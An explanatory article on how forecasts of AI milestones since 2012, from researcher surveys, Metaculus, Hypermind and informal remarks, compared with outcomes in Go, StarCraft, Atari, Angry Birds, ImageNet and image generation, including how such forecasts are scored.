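# How forecasts of AI milestones since 2012 compared with what happened

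## How AI milestones are forecast and scored

An AI milestone forecast is a prediction, usually with a date or a probability, that artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a particular achievement, such as beating a champion at Go, working out the shape of a protein, winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, or folding laundry. Researchers have made such predictions since the field began, mostly in passing. In the mid-2010s, survey teams, companies and websites began collecting hundreds of numerical forecasts, with terms fixed in advance, and the dates for many of them have now passed.

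Many of these forecasts concern a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. The state of the art on a benchmark is the best score any system has reached by a given date. When a forecast comes due, someone judges what happened using criteria written in advance, and that judgment is the forecast's resolution. The resolution can depend on details in the criteria, such as whether a system may use a calculator on a mathematics test.

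The record starts in 2012 because of deep learning. In deep learning, a programmer sets up a neural network, many layers of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers, instead of writing rules for recognising, say, a cat. A training procedure then adjusts those numbers over many examples until the network's answers are right. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network called AlexNet in a contest to label photographs. The right label was missing from its five best guesses 15.3% of the time, far less often than for its nearest rival, according to TechRepublic's *Computer History Museum Releases Original AlexNet Code*. AlexNet was the first to combine deep neural networks, a very large dataset and graphics chips, according to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*.

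The computation used in training also began growing faster around then. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) gives a doubling time of 17 to 29 months before deep learning and 4 to 9 months afterwards. Over ten years, doubling every two years multiplies a quantity by 32, while doubling every six months multiplies it by about a million. The starting year is a convention, since the trend looks nearly the same whether the deep learning era begins in 2010 or 2012.

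### Where the numbers come from

The loosest forecasts are informal remarks, such as a researcher telling a journalist or a colleague that something is ten years off. These remarks generally come without a probability, and often without saying what would count as the thing happening. Only the researcher's reputation is at stake, and not by much, because few people go back and check. Experts may also forecast better when they have to write down a number. In *AI forecasting two years in*, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2023) found AI experts' formal forecasts noticeably better than the opinions he had heard from experts a year earlier. He guessed that effort explained part of the gap, since the earlier opinions came from hallway conversations, while the formal forecasts had a little money at stake. He also allowed that experts who register a forecast may be better forecasters to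 begin with.

Surveys of researchers are more systematic. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. The survey covered when 32 narrow tasks would become feasible, with each task put to a random subset of at least 24 people. Some respondents gave the years by which they thought a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, while others gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve through each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average crossed 50%.

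The two wordings produce different answers, even though both are meant to elicit points on the same curve. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the exercise with 2,778 respondents for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asking when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People who supplied dates put the even-odds point 17 years away, and people who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. Wording alone doubled the estimate, which adds a lot of uncertainty to any survey date. Nobody knows which wording is more accurate, so the researchers give the two equal weight.

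Respondents in 2023 could claim $50 for taking part, regardless of how carefully they answered. Grace and colleagues also point out that their respondents are experts in AI research, which is a different skill from forecasting its progress.

Paid forecasting platforms pay forecasters according to their accuracy. Hypermind, the most important one for AI, runs a free prediction market open to anyone, awards prizes to the best predictors, and recruits from them a panel of several hundred proven forecasters, as its head explains in ActuIA's *Forecasting the evolution of artificial intelligence*. In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts through Hypermind of the state of the art on four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. Forecasters entered a probability distribution over possible scores. Such platforms typically pay by a proper scoring rule, a formula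 under which people do best, on average, by stating their true beliefs.

The prizes were modest. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives a prize pool of $5,000 per question over four years, an average of $1,250 a year for all the forecasters together. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to a single group, Samotsvety, for a separate forecast on one benchmark. Hypermind's interface also capped how wide a distribution could be on some questions, which Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, complained about in his notes at the time. The cap partly explains why a few of the Hypermind forecasts look overconfident.

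Community sites usually reward forecasters with a public score and a place in the rankings rather than money. On Metaculus, the best known, users answer a yes-or-no question by giving a probability between 0.1% and 99.9%. The site combines their answers into a community prediction, a median that takes account of when people forecast. Because Metaculus scores a prediction for as long as it stands, users have a reason to forecast early and to update when news arrives.

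On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as a dollar, if an event happens. A price of 30 cents on a one-dollar contract corresponds roughly to a 30% probability, and anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. This works less well for distant events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, note that a trader's capital stays locked up until the question resolves, and that a rich participant can move the price in a thinly traded market. Some traders own a stake in AI companies and might want a particular price whether or not it is accurate.

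Tournaments put the same questions to a fixed group of people over a fixed period, which lets researchers compare different kinds of forecasters. The main example for AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record in earlier tournaments. They answered 172 questions, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the questions had resolved, only some of them about AI. The institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is closer to a survey and questions its panel of experts and strong forecasters every month.

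Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that a proper scoring rule rewards honesty when everyone is paid according to their score, but that a single prize for the winner undermines this incentive. A forecaster who would otherwise finish tenth wins nothing, so may do better with a reckless forecast that has some chance of winning. Metaculus awarded $43,500 by rank in one AI tournament. It now divides the prize pool among everyone with a positive total score, in proportion to the square of that score, and considers this close to proper if the tournament has enough independent questions.

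### "When?" and "how much by then?"

Nearly every forecast of an AI milestone predicts either when something will happen or what the score will be on a given date. The prediction can be a single date or score, or a set of probabilities for different dates or scores.

Questions about when a milestone will happen are closer to what most people want to know, but they are harder to score. One reason is that the event can be hard to define in a way that can be checked. In the 2023 survey, a task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it within a year if it chose to, but laboratories do not announce what they could have built. Scoring early also skews the results, because a question such as "will this happen before 2030?" can resolve before its deadline only as a yes. A tally of the resolved questions halfway through will therefore include many milestones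 that came sooner than expected and none that came later, even if the forecasters have no bias.

"How much by then" questions avoid this because they resolve on a set date whatever happens. But a benchmark score may be a poor measure of the ability people care about, and a result published one day late does not count.

### Medians, intervals and percentiles

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability distribution for next June's best score on a benchmark. The forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to be above or below the median, say 60%. A 90% credible interval, say 45% to 80%, is a range the forecaster believes has a 90% chance of containing the result. The remaining 10% is normally split evenly between scores below the range and scores above it.

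A group's median is usually the middle answer. If three people expect a milestone in 2025, 2030 and 2060, the median is 2030, and it would still be 2030 if the last person said 2200. Several organisers, including the AI Futures Project in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, take the median of everyone's individual medians. The researcher surveys instead average respondents' whole probability curves, so a few people with extreme views can move the result.

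Once a result is known, its percentile in the forecaster's distribution is the probability the forecaster had given to a lower result. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts of June 2023 scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. The MATH score fell at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, so his median forecast was slightly too high. The MMLU score fell at his 66th percentile, so his median forecast for that exam was slightly too low.

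Underprediction means forecasting a later date for a capability, or a lower score, than what happened, and overprediction is the reverse. When a forecast is an underprediction, the actual score falls at a high percentile of the forecast distribution, but the actual date falls at a low percentile because the capability arrived earlier than forecast.

### Scoring a probability

The most common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. Suppose three forecasters give a milestone a 10%, a 30% and a 50% chance of happening by the end of the year.

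| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Long-run average if the true chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the milestone arrives, the 10% forecaster scores badly and the 50% forecaster scores best. The last column shows why that ranking can be wrong. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the average score over many such questions is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest (best) when q equals p. Forecasters can therefore expect their best average score when they report the probability they believe, which makes the scoring rule proper.

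Some plausible scoring rules give dishonest forecasts a higher average score than honest ones. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards points equal to the probability placed on the correct outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster who honestly says 17% averages 0.72 points, while one who falsely says 5% averages 0.80.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score below 0. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't.

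### One miss, and many

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that events given a 10% chance happen one time in ten. A calibrated forecaster who gives 10% to each of ten unrelated milestones has a 65% chance of seeing at least one of them happen, so a critic looking for an embarrassing miss will usually find one. When a 10% event does happen, it is only weak evidence against the forecaster, because it favours a rival who said 30% by just three to one.

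Half of all outcomes should land above a good forecaster's median. The chance of ten unrelated benchmark results in a row landing above it by luck is 1 in 1,024, so a forecaster with such a run probably tends to predict too low. If results keep falling outside the credible intervals on both sides, the intervals are too narrow. Steinhardt thinks most novices make this second mistake.

The fuller test looks at the percentile of the forecast where each outcome fell. If forecasts are unbiased and calibrated, outcomes should spread evenly from the 0th percentile to the 100th, and a cluster near either end indicates bias. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, ran this test on forecasts commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, 69 of which had resolved. They showed no sign of bias overall. By subject, however, forecasters had underpredicted benchmark scores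 and overpredicted computing power and the number of research papers, and these errors cancelled out in the combined results.

These calculations assume that the questions are unrelated, but in AI they seldom are. One new language model can raise the best scores in mathematics, law and programming in the same week, so ten forecasts that miss because of that model should count as closer to one miss than ten.

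## Go and other games

The best-known surprise in AI forecasting came in Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but in 2014 the best Go programs still needed a head start of four stones to beat a top professional. Then a program called AlphaGo beat one professional without a head start in October 2015, and one of the strongest players in the world in March 2016. This was about a decade earlier than the forecasts people usually quote had predicted, but other forecasts had been much more accurate.

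### Why Go looked hard

A traditional chess program builds a tree of its possible moves, the replies to each, and so on, then scores the positions at the ends of the branches. In Go the tree is far too big for this. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 moves per game for Go, against 35 and 80 for chess. That means there are roughly 10^360 possible sequences of moves in Go and 10^124 in chess.

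Scoring a position was arguably the bigger problem. A chess program can get a decent estimate by adding up the values of the pieces. A Go stone matters only if the opponent can't capture it, and working that out can require looking many moves ahead. David Levy, who had worked on game-playing programs for most of his life, complained in *The Games Computers Play* (HuffPost UK) that strong players often prefer one side because its stones have "better shape" but can't explain or quantify this for a programmer.

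From about 2005, programmers avoided the problem with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays many random games from a position to the end and uses the share it wins as the position's score. It then spends more time on the moves that are doing well. In July 2014 the Go programmers Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto reported in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* that programs had caught up with the best humans on a small 9-by-9 board, but were only as good as a very strong amateur on the full board, and that progress had slowed.

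### The forecasts before AlphaGo

The most quoted forecast comes from Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the leading Monte Carlo programs. In May 2014 a Wired reporter asked him when a machine would win without a head start. "I think maybe ten years," he said in *The Mystery of Go* (2014), adding that he did not like to make predictions. The reporter thought even ten years might be too optimistic.

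Levy's forecast was much further off. For years he had told people that a program would reach world champion level in about 2035. His record until then was good. He had correctly named 1997 as the year a program would first beat the world chess champion in a match, and had won two bets that no computer would beat him at chess. He explained his Go forecast in early 2016, when he already knew it was wrong, and said he had missed because he didn't foresee that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, would work on the problem.

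Feng-Hsiung Hsu made a better forecast in 2007. Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that won the 1997 chess match, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* that a world-champion Go machine was possible within ten years. He got the date right but the method wrong. He expected the machine to win by brute force, searching perhaps a trillion positions per second, and he thought Monte Carlo methods, which AlphaGo used, would play no significant role.

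By 2014, Schaeffer found it plausible that a computer would soon beat the top Go players. Ten years earlier, he had not expected that to happen in his lifetime.

### How AlphaGo won

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks to deal with both old problems. The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move, so the search can concentrate on a few plausible ones. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, first trained this network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from an internet Go server. It predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. A copy of the network then improved by playing against other versions of itself until it beat the original in more than 80% of games.

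AlphaGo's other network, the value network, estimates from a position who will win, a judgement nobody had been able to write down as a formula. Silver and colleagues first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised them because successive positions differ by a single stone and share one result. They therefore generated 30 million new positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself. During a match, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout. This combination won at least 95% of its games against versions that left out one of the components.

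DeepMind tested AlphaGo in private against the European champion, Fan Hui, on 5–9 October 2015. AlphaGo won 5–0, the first win by a computer over a professional on the full board without a head start, according to Google Research's *AlphaGo*. The result became public only in late January 2016. By then DeepMind had arranged a March match against Lee Sedol of South Korea, a far stronger player.

Many people still expected Lee to win. Schaeffer compared AlphaGo to an inexperienced child prodigy and said he would bet on Lee, although he thought the program might reach the top "within a year or two", as quoted in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, according to CTV News' *Human champion confident of beating computer in ancient Chinese game*. On the eve of the match he was less sure, and The Korea Times' *Lee Se-dol confident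 about beating AlphaGo* (2016) reported him saying that AlphaGo could perhaps imitate human intuition a little. In a poll on a Go players' forum, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (2016), 80 of 113 voters picked Lee and 23 picked AlphaGo.

Forecasting websites did better. Just before the first game, Metaculus gave AlphaGo a 64% chance of winning the match and Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, gave it 65%. AlphaGo won 4–1 (Janjevic, 2016, *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*). A 64% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.13 for that result, where lower is better, while a 20% forecast would have scored 0.64. The sites may then have become too confident in AlphaGo. With three games left, Metaculus forecasters gave Lee a 25% chance of winning at least one (*Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*), and he won the fourth game. In May 2017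 an improved AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0.

### Was AlphaGo a decade early?

The AlphaGo paper's summary describes beating a professional as "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". Victoria Krakovna, an AI researcher, told Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, that many experts had not expected this within ten years, and Francesca Rossi of IBM said she had not expected it so soon. But these are recollections, made after the result, of what the field had generally believed.

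Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, objected at the time that nobody had rigorously tried to find out what experts expected. The ten-year figure came from a few quotable people, mainly Coulom, and Brundage and others had publicly called Coulom too pessimistic well before DeepMind announced its win. In 2015 Brundage had asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling said five years at most. At a gathering of game AI specialists around the same time, attendees generally agreed that a serious effort by a company such as Google could speed up progress.

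Brundage also looked at the trend in how well Go programs played. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended that trend and predicted that computers would pass the best humans in about four years, which was only one year off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar method in a 2014 book. Programs were then improving by about one amateur rank a year, and he wrote that at that rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

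| Forecaster | Made in | Expected date | Compared with March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu | 2007 | By 2017 | Within his limit |
| Yamashita | 2011 | About 2015 | 1 year too soon |
| Coulom | 2014 | About 2024 | 8 years too late |
| Bostrom | 2014 | About 2024 | 8 years too late |
| Bowling | 2015 | By 2020 | Within his limit |
| Levy | From the 1990s | About 2035 | 19 years too late |

Brundage's evidence has some of the same weaknesses as the claim he was attacking. Bowling's answer was another informal remark, and Yamashita's line looks accurate partly because he drew it before progress slowed. Brundage conceded that a forecaster redoing the exercise in early 2015 would probably have predicted a later date, though he doubted it would have been ten or more years away. He thought AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of the trend, and that forecasters should have expected some jump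 once a large company applied new people, data and hardware to a problem small teams had been working on.

The size of AlphaGo's jump in strength fits "a few years" better than "a decade". The single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and 77% of its games against Crazy Stone after giving it a four-stone head start. Each stone is worth roughly one amateur rank, and a 77% win rate adds about one more, so AlphaGo was around five ranks ahead of Crazy Stone. At Bostrom's rate of one rank a year, that is about five years of progress.

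Only one forecast from before the news gave a proper probability. Metaculus opened the question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) on 22 December 2015. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the forecast was about 30% until DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result, then jumped to 90%. Alexander treats this as evidence that the forecasters were as surprised as everyone else. But someone who thought the event was ten years off would give a lower probability than 30% for a single year. If the chance stayed at 30% a year, the event would become more likely than not within two years. The question did set a lower bar than the forecasts in the table, since a win against any professional would count, and by late 2015 forecasters could know that Google and Facebook were both investing in Go. Still, these forecasters were much closer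 than Coulom.

### StarCraft and Atari

DeepMind next took on StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. On 24 January 2019 DeepMind (2019) announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten Grzegorz Komincz, a top professional who plays as "MaNa". The median forecast in Metaculus' *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional* was then 8 August 2019, over six months away. According to *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, a Metaculus essay on the site's record, the community had thought the event that settled the question was 18 months away before it happened.

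The miss was fairly mild. The forecasters had put a 25% chance on a date before 29 January, so the result fell just below the 25th percentile. They also didn't know that AlphaStar had already won. It beat MaNa 5–0 on 19 December 2018, and DeepMind kept the result secret for five weeks, according to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. In early November Oriol Vinyals, presenting the project, had told an audience that it was "still a bit early in the research" for them to play against AlphaStar.

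Scientific American reported that DeepMind declared the StarCraft challenge complete even though AlphaStar's final version could not beat the world's top player. Some opponents also noticed it performing actions that a human could hardly manage. In November 2019 the Metaculus user SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050 (2019) set a harder test in *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* The community expected no such win before the question closed on 30 November 2023, and none came.

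Progress on Atari games, a standard test for programs that learn by trial and error, was also faster than experts expected. In 2020 DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten a human baseline on all 57 games in the usual set. Respondents to the 2016 survey had given a similar achievement a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, thought the milestone had more likely than not been reached, but had several reservations. Only about 20 people had answered each version of the question, and the human testers had practised each game for only about two hours, so they were much weaker than the best players.

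### Poker, Montezuma's Revenge and Angry Birds

Other game forecasts were too optimistic or had deadlines that came too soon. In 2016 Metaculus asked whether a program would master poker with three or more players, which is harder than the two-player game. The question resolved as no, two years before a program called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. The final forecast was near the middle of the range, so it would have earned a middling score either way. Metaculus did not ask the question again before Pluribus won.

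Montezuma's Revenge, one of the 57 Atari games, is hard for a learning program because the player scores nothing until completing a long and precise series of moves. Agent57 beat the human baseline on it in 2020. But Metaculus had set a stricter test, which included exploring all the rooms and learning from no more than 50 million frames of play. The best system identified in the essay had used 1.2 billion frames, 24 times the limit, and had still missed some rooms. By then, the community's predicted date was two and a half years past. The game therefore counts as an early success under the survey's wording but a late one under Metaculus's.

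The clearest overprediction was for Angry Birds, a phone game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to knock down structures. Since 2012 researchers have held an annual contest to build a program that plays new levels as well as the best humans. *Angry Birds as a Challenge for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the programs see only screenshots and have no access to the game's internal physics. In October 2016 forecasters began answering Metaculus' *Will AI defeat human in the 2017 Angry Birds challenge?*, and they settled on a 60% chance that AI would win. The humans won, according to TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference*. That gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

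The contest's organisers, Renz, Ge and colleagues, were also hopeful, and asked in *AI meets Angry Birds* (2019) whether AI would overtake humans that year. GamesBeat reported that one deep learning program beat four expert players on some levels, but that its total over 21 levels was lower than theirs. By December 2022, no deep learning program had reached the semi-finals. The organisers, quoted in *Angry AI Birds* (2022), said that none of the best programs came close to good human players. Most of them looked for a good shot with the current bird and did not plan ahead.

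In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected a program to surpass the best Angry Birds players by 31 January 2026, and to learn Montezuma's Revenge in under half an hour by 28 February 2026. Both dates have passed, and no well-publicised result settles either question. There is also no well-publicised result showing a program beating a top-ten StarCraft player. The lack of such results is weak evidence about what current AI could do in these games, because laboratories have had little reason to return to them.

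## Recognising and generating images and video

Forecasts about games and image recognition are fairly easy to settle, because a game has a winner and a recognition test gives a percentage score. Forecasts about AI-generated pictures and films are harder to settle, because somebody has to judge whether the results are good enough. The outcomes of several of these forecasts depended as much on the judge as on the technology.

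### ImageNet

ImageNet is the collection of photographs used in the contest that AlexNet won in 2012. For each photograph, programs had five guesses at the correct category out of 1,000. The lowest error rate fell from 28.2% at the first contest in 2010 to AlexNet's 15.3%. By 2015 a network with 152 layers had reached about 4.5%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

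No well-known forecast from before 2012 gave numbers for these scores. People probably expected slow progress, since *Helping robots see the big picture* describes machine vision as having improved only incrementally until then. The closest to a numerical forecast was about CIFAR-10, an easier test with ten categories such as birds, cats and dogs. In 2011 the best program got about 80% right. Andrej Karpathy, a computer vision researcher, sorted 400 of the pictures by hand and got about 94%. In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011), he guessed that programs would struggle to get above 80% and might top out at 85–90%, partly because he thought the training set had too few examples. By 2015 programs had reached 95%, and he added a note calling his prediction "way off".

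Forecasts of human-level performance on ImageNet for 2012 and for 2015 could both be called right, depending on how much training the humans had. Machines are often said to have overtaken humans in 2015, based on a human error rate of 5.1%. That rate comes from the better of two trained annotators, who labelled 1,500 images. Reaching it took "a lot of training", according to the web page where Karpathy lets visitors try the test. Untrained people do much worse. When AI Impacts had five people take the test, their median error rate was 19%, which AlexNet had already beaten in 2012.

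The median respondent to the 2016 survey of researchers gave AI an even chance of correctly grouping unseen objects within four and a half years, and of labelling images after a single example within eight. Patrick Levermore checked the survey's forecasts in February 2023 and judged that AI had managed the first task but not the second (Levermore, 2023). Neither forecast was clearly wrong, because only the first median date had passed by then. Steinhardt's forecasting contest included questions on recognising actions in video and on resisting deliberately altered images.

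### Karpathy's photograph

A program could score well on ImageNet without understanding what was going on in a picture. *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (Karpathy, 2012) illustrated this with a photograph of a man weighing himself in a hallway while Barack Obama secretly presses a foot on the scale. To get the joke, a viewer has to recognise Obama from a few pixels, avoid counting reflections in the mirrors as extra people, work out where the foot is in three dimensions, and know that pressing on a scale raises the reading. The viewer also has to realise that the man can't see Obama, that the number will confuse him, and that the people in the background find this funny.

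Karpathy called the state of the field "pathetic" compared with this task. He gave no date, only "very, very far", so nobody can properly score the essay as a forecast. He also doubted that much more data and a few better training tricks would be enough, and suspected that computers might need bodies and years of experience of the world.

Programs began to meet some of his demands about ten years later. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, April 2022) described a DeepMind system that answers questions about pictures. A vision network condenses each picture into a small set of numbers, and extra layers feed these into a language model, which writes the answer. When given a photograph of an elephant in the back of a truck, the system output that this was odd because elephants don't usually travel that way. Its answer about a photograph of a dog destroying a sofa was that the person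 was angry.

Alayrac and colleagues selected these examples but also published failures. When they asked whom a person in a photograph was texting, which the photograph did not show, Flamingo answered "The driver". By 2022 a program could sometimes explain why a scene was strange or how somebody felt, but these examples were simpler than Karpathy's joke, which depends on what several people know about each other. His guess about bodies looks wrong so far, since Flamingo was trained only on material from the web.

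*Flamingo* (Azerbayev, 2023), from a Yale course that spring, used Karpathy's photograph as a challenge for such systems. The photograph is a poor test for newer models because Karpathy's explanation of the joke is on the web and could be in their training data.

AI has been weaker at judging three-dimensional layout. Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models on standard vision tasks in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*. The models were notably better at identifying what was in a picture than at working out its geometry, and they trailed the best specialised programs on every task. Models that reason before answering, such as OpenAI's o3, did better on geometry. OpenAI has released much stronger models since, so these results may understate what AI can do in late 2026.

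If "really, really far" meant several decades, Karpathy was too pessimistic. If it meant ten years, he was about right.

### A bet on five pictures

By 2022, programs could also generate pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 often included everything requested but combined it incorrectly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that he expected a few months of research to fix such problems. A reader called Vitor replied that the program lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving this seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI.

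In June 2022 they bet $100 on it, as Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available image model ten tries at each of these pictures:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder that holds a key in its mouth
- a man in a factory, in oils, looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
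- an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- a farmer in a cathedral, in pixel art, with a red basketball

Alexander would win if the model got every detail right in at least one of ten tries for at least three of the five prompts. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle disagreements.

Three months later, Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He thought Google's Imagen had drawn the cat, the llama and the farmer correctly. Imagen would not draw people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he accepted a robot in a hat as the farmer. Google had announced Imagen in May 2022, so by his standard, AI could probably pass the test before he made the bet.

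Alexander's readers objected. Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI then showed the pictures to ten of its raters, and only the cat clearly passed. The raters split five to five on the best llama picture, partly because the supposed bell looked like a globe. None thought the robot looked like a farmer or was inside a cathedral, and most of the basketballs looked orange. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

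| Date | Model | Pictures right | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

Forecasters expected the bet to end sooner than it did. The Metaculus community gave a 90% chance that a model would pass to Chen's satisfaction in 2023 (*In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality*, 2022). The question resolved as no, for a Brier score of 0.81. Alexander mentions prediction market users who gave it 62%, which would score 0.38. DALL-E 3 was only one picture short of passing. The forecasters had to predict how strict Chen would be as well as how good the models would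 get.

GPT-4o resolved the question by getting every picture right on the first try. In one picture, Gwern was willing to call the basketball red because the whole image had a yellow tint.

Vitor was too pessimistic, at least about these five pictures. Alexander's original forecast of a few months was almost exactly right by his own, more generous marking, but too optimistic by Surge AI's, under which no model had passed after 19 months.

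Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long stressed that compositionality is hard for these models, accepted that Alexander had won on the terms of the bet. But in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, he disputed the larger claim that AI had mastered it. Alexander himself had some evidence for Marcus's view. GPT-4o still made mistakes when he asked it for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven holding a key. That result may be out of date, since Gwern's *‘GPT-4o media’ directory* reports that OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in 2026.

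### Why picture quality is hard to forecast

One way to measure picture quality is to show people images from two models and ask which they prefer. OpenAI did this for DALL-E 2, but Metaculus' essay on AI milestones described the method as a poor basis for a forecasting question. A preference test only ranks one model against another, and a new model can win even if it still can't draw a raven with a key.

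People also judge images by different criteria. When Surge AI asked 20 raters to compare Imagen with DALL-E 2 on the bet's pictures, they preferred Imagen on three and DALL-E 2 on two. Alexander had given Imagen a score of three and DALL-E 2 a score of zero. Some raters preferred DALL-E 2 because its style was closer to what the prompt asked for, even though it had misplaced some of the objects.

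A checklist is more objective. The judge counts the objects and checks attribute binding, meaning whether each colour, hat or bell belongs to the right object. Surge AI asked DALL-E 2 for a red cat on a blue dog, with a black pig flying overhead. None of the pictures had a blue dog or a flying pig, and only one cat was red. Most judges would agree on that, but disagreements arise when a model is nearly right, as with the orange basketball, or when the prompt is ambiguous. For example, some raters weren't sure whether the top hat belonged on the cat or on the robot looking at it.

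The number of tries allowed also affects the result. If a model draws each of the five scenes correctly only one time in ten, ten tries give it a 65% chance of getting any particular scene right at least once, and a 77% chance of doing so for three or more of the five. With one try per prompt, its chance of getting three or more right would be less than 1%. Such a model would probably meet the terms of Alexander's bet, even though anyone using it would find it unreliable.

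Forecasters can ask about the commercial use of AI-generated pictures instead of judging their quality. One Metaculus question was when the Japanese comics magazine *Shonen Jump* would publish AI-generated work and credit the AI as an author. In its essay, Metaculus noted that the predicted date kept getting closer, and took this as a sign that progress had surprised forecasters. But a magazine might refuse to credit an AI as an author no matter how well the AI draws.

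### Video and films

One question in the 2016 survey, as Levermore summarises it, was about generating video from a photograph. The median answers were a 10% chance within five years, 50% within ten and 90% within twenty. Levermore judged that AI had done it by February 2023, more than three years before the ten-year date. A straight line between the five-year and ten-year answers puts February 2023 at about the 22nd percentile, so the forecast was too slow, but not wildly. Answers to the survey's two wordings agreed on this task. Levermore admits that his rulings were somewhat subjective, and his short label doesn't specify how good the video had to be.

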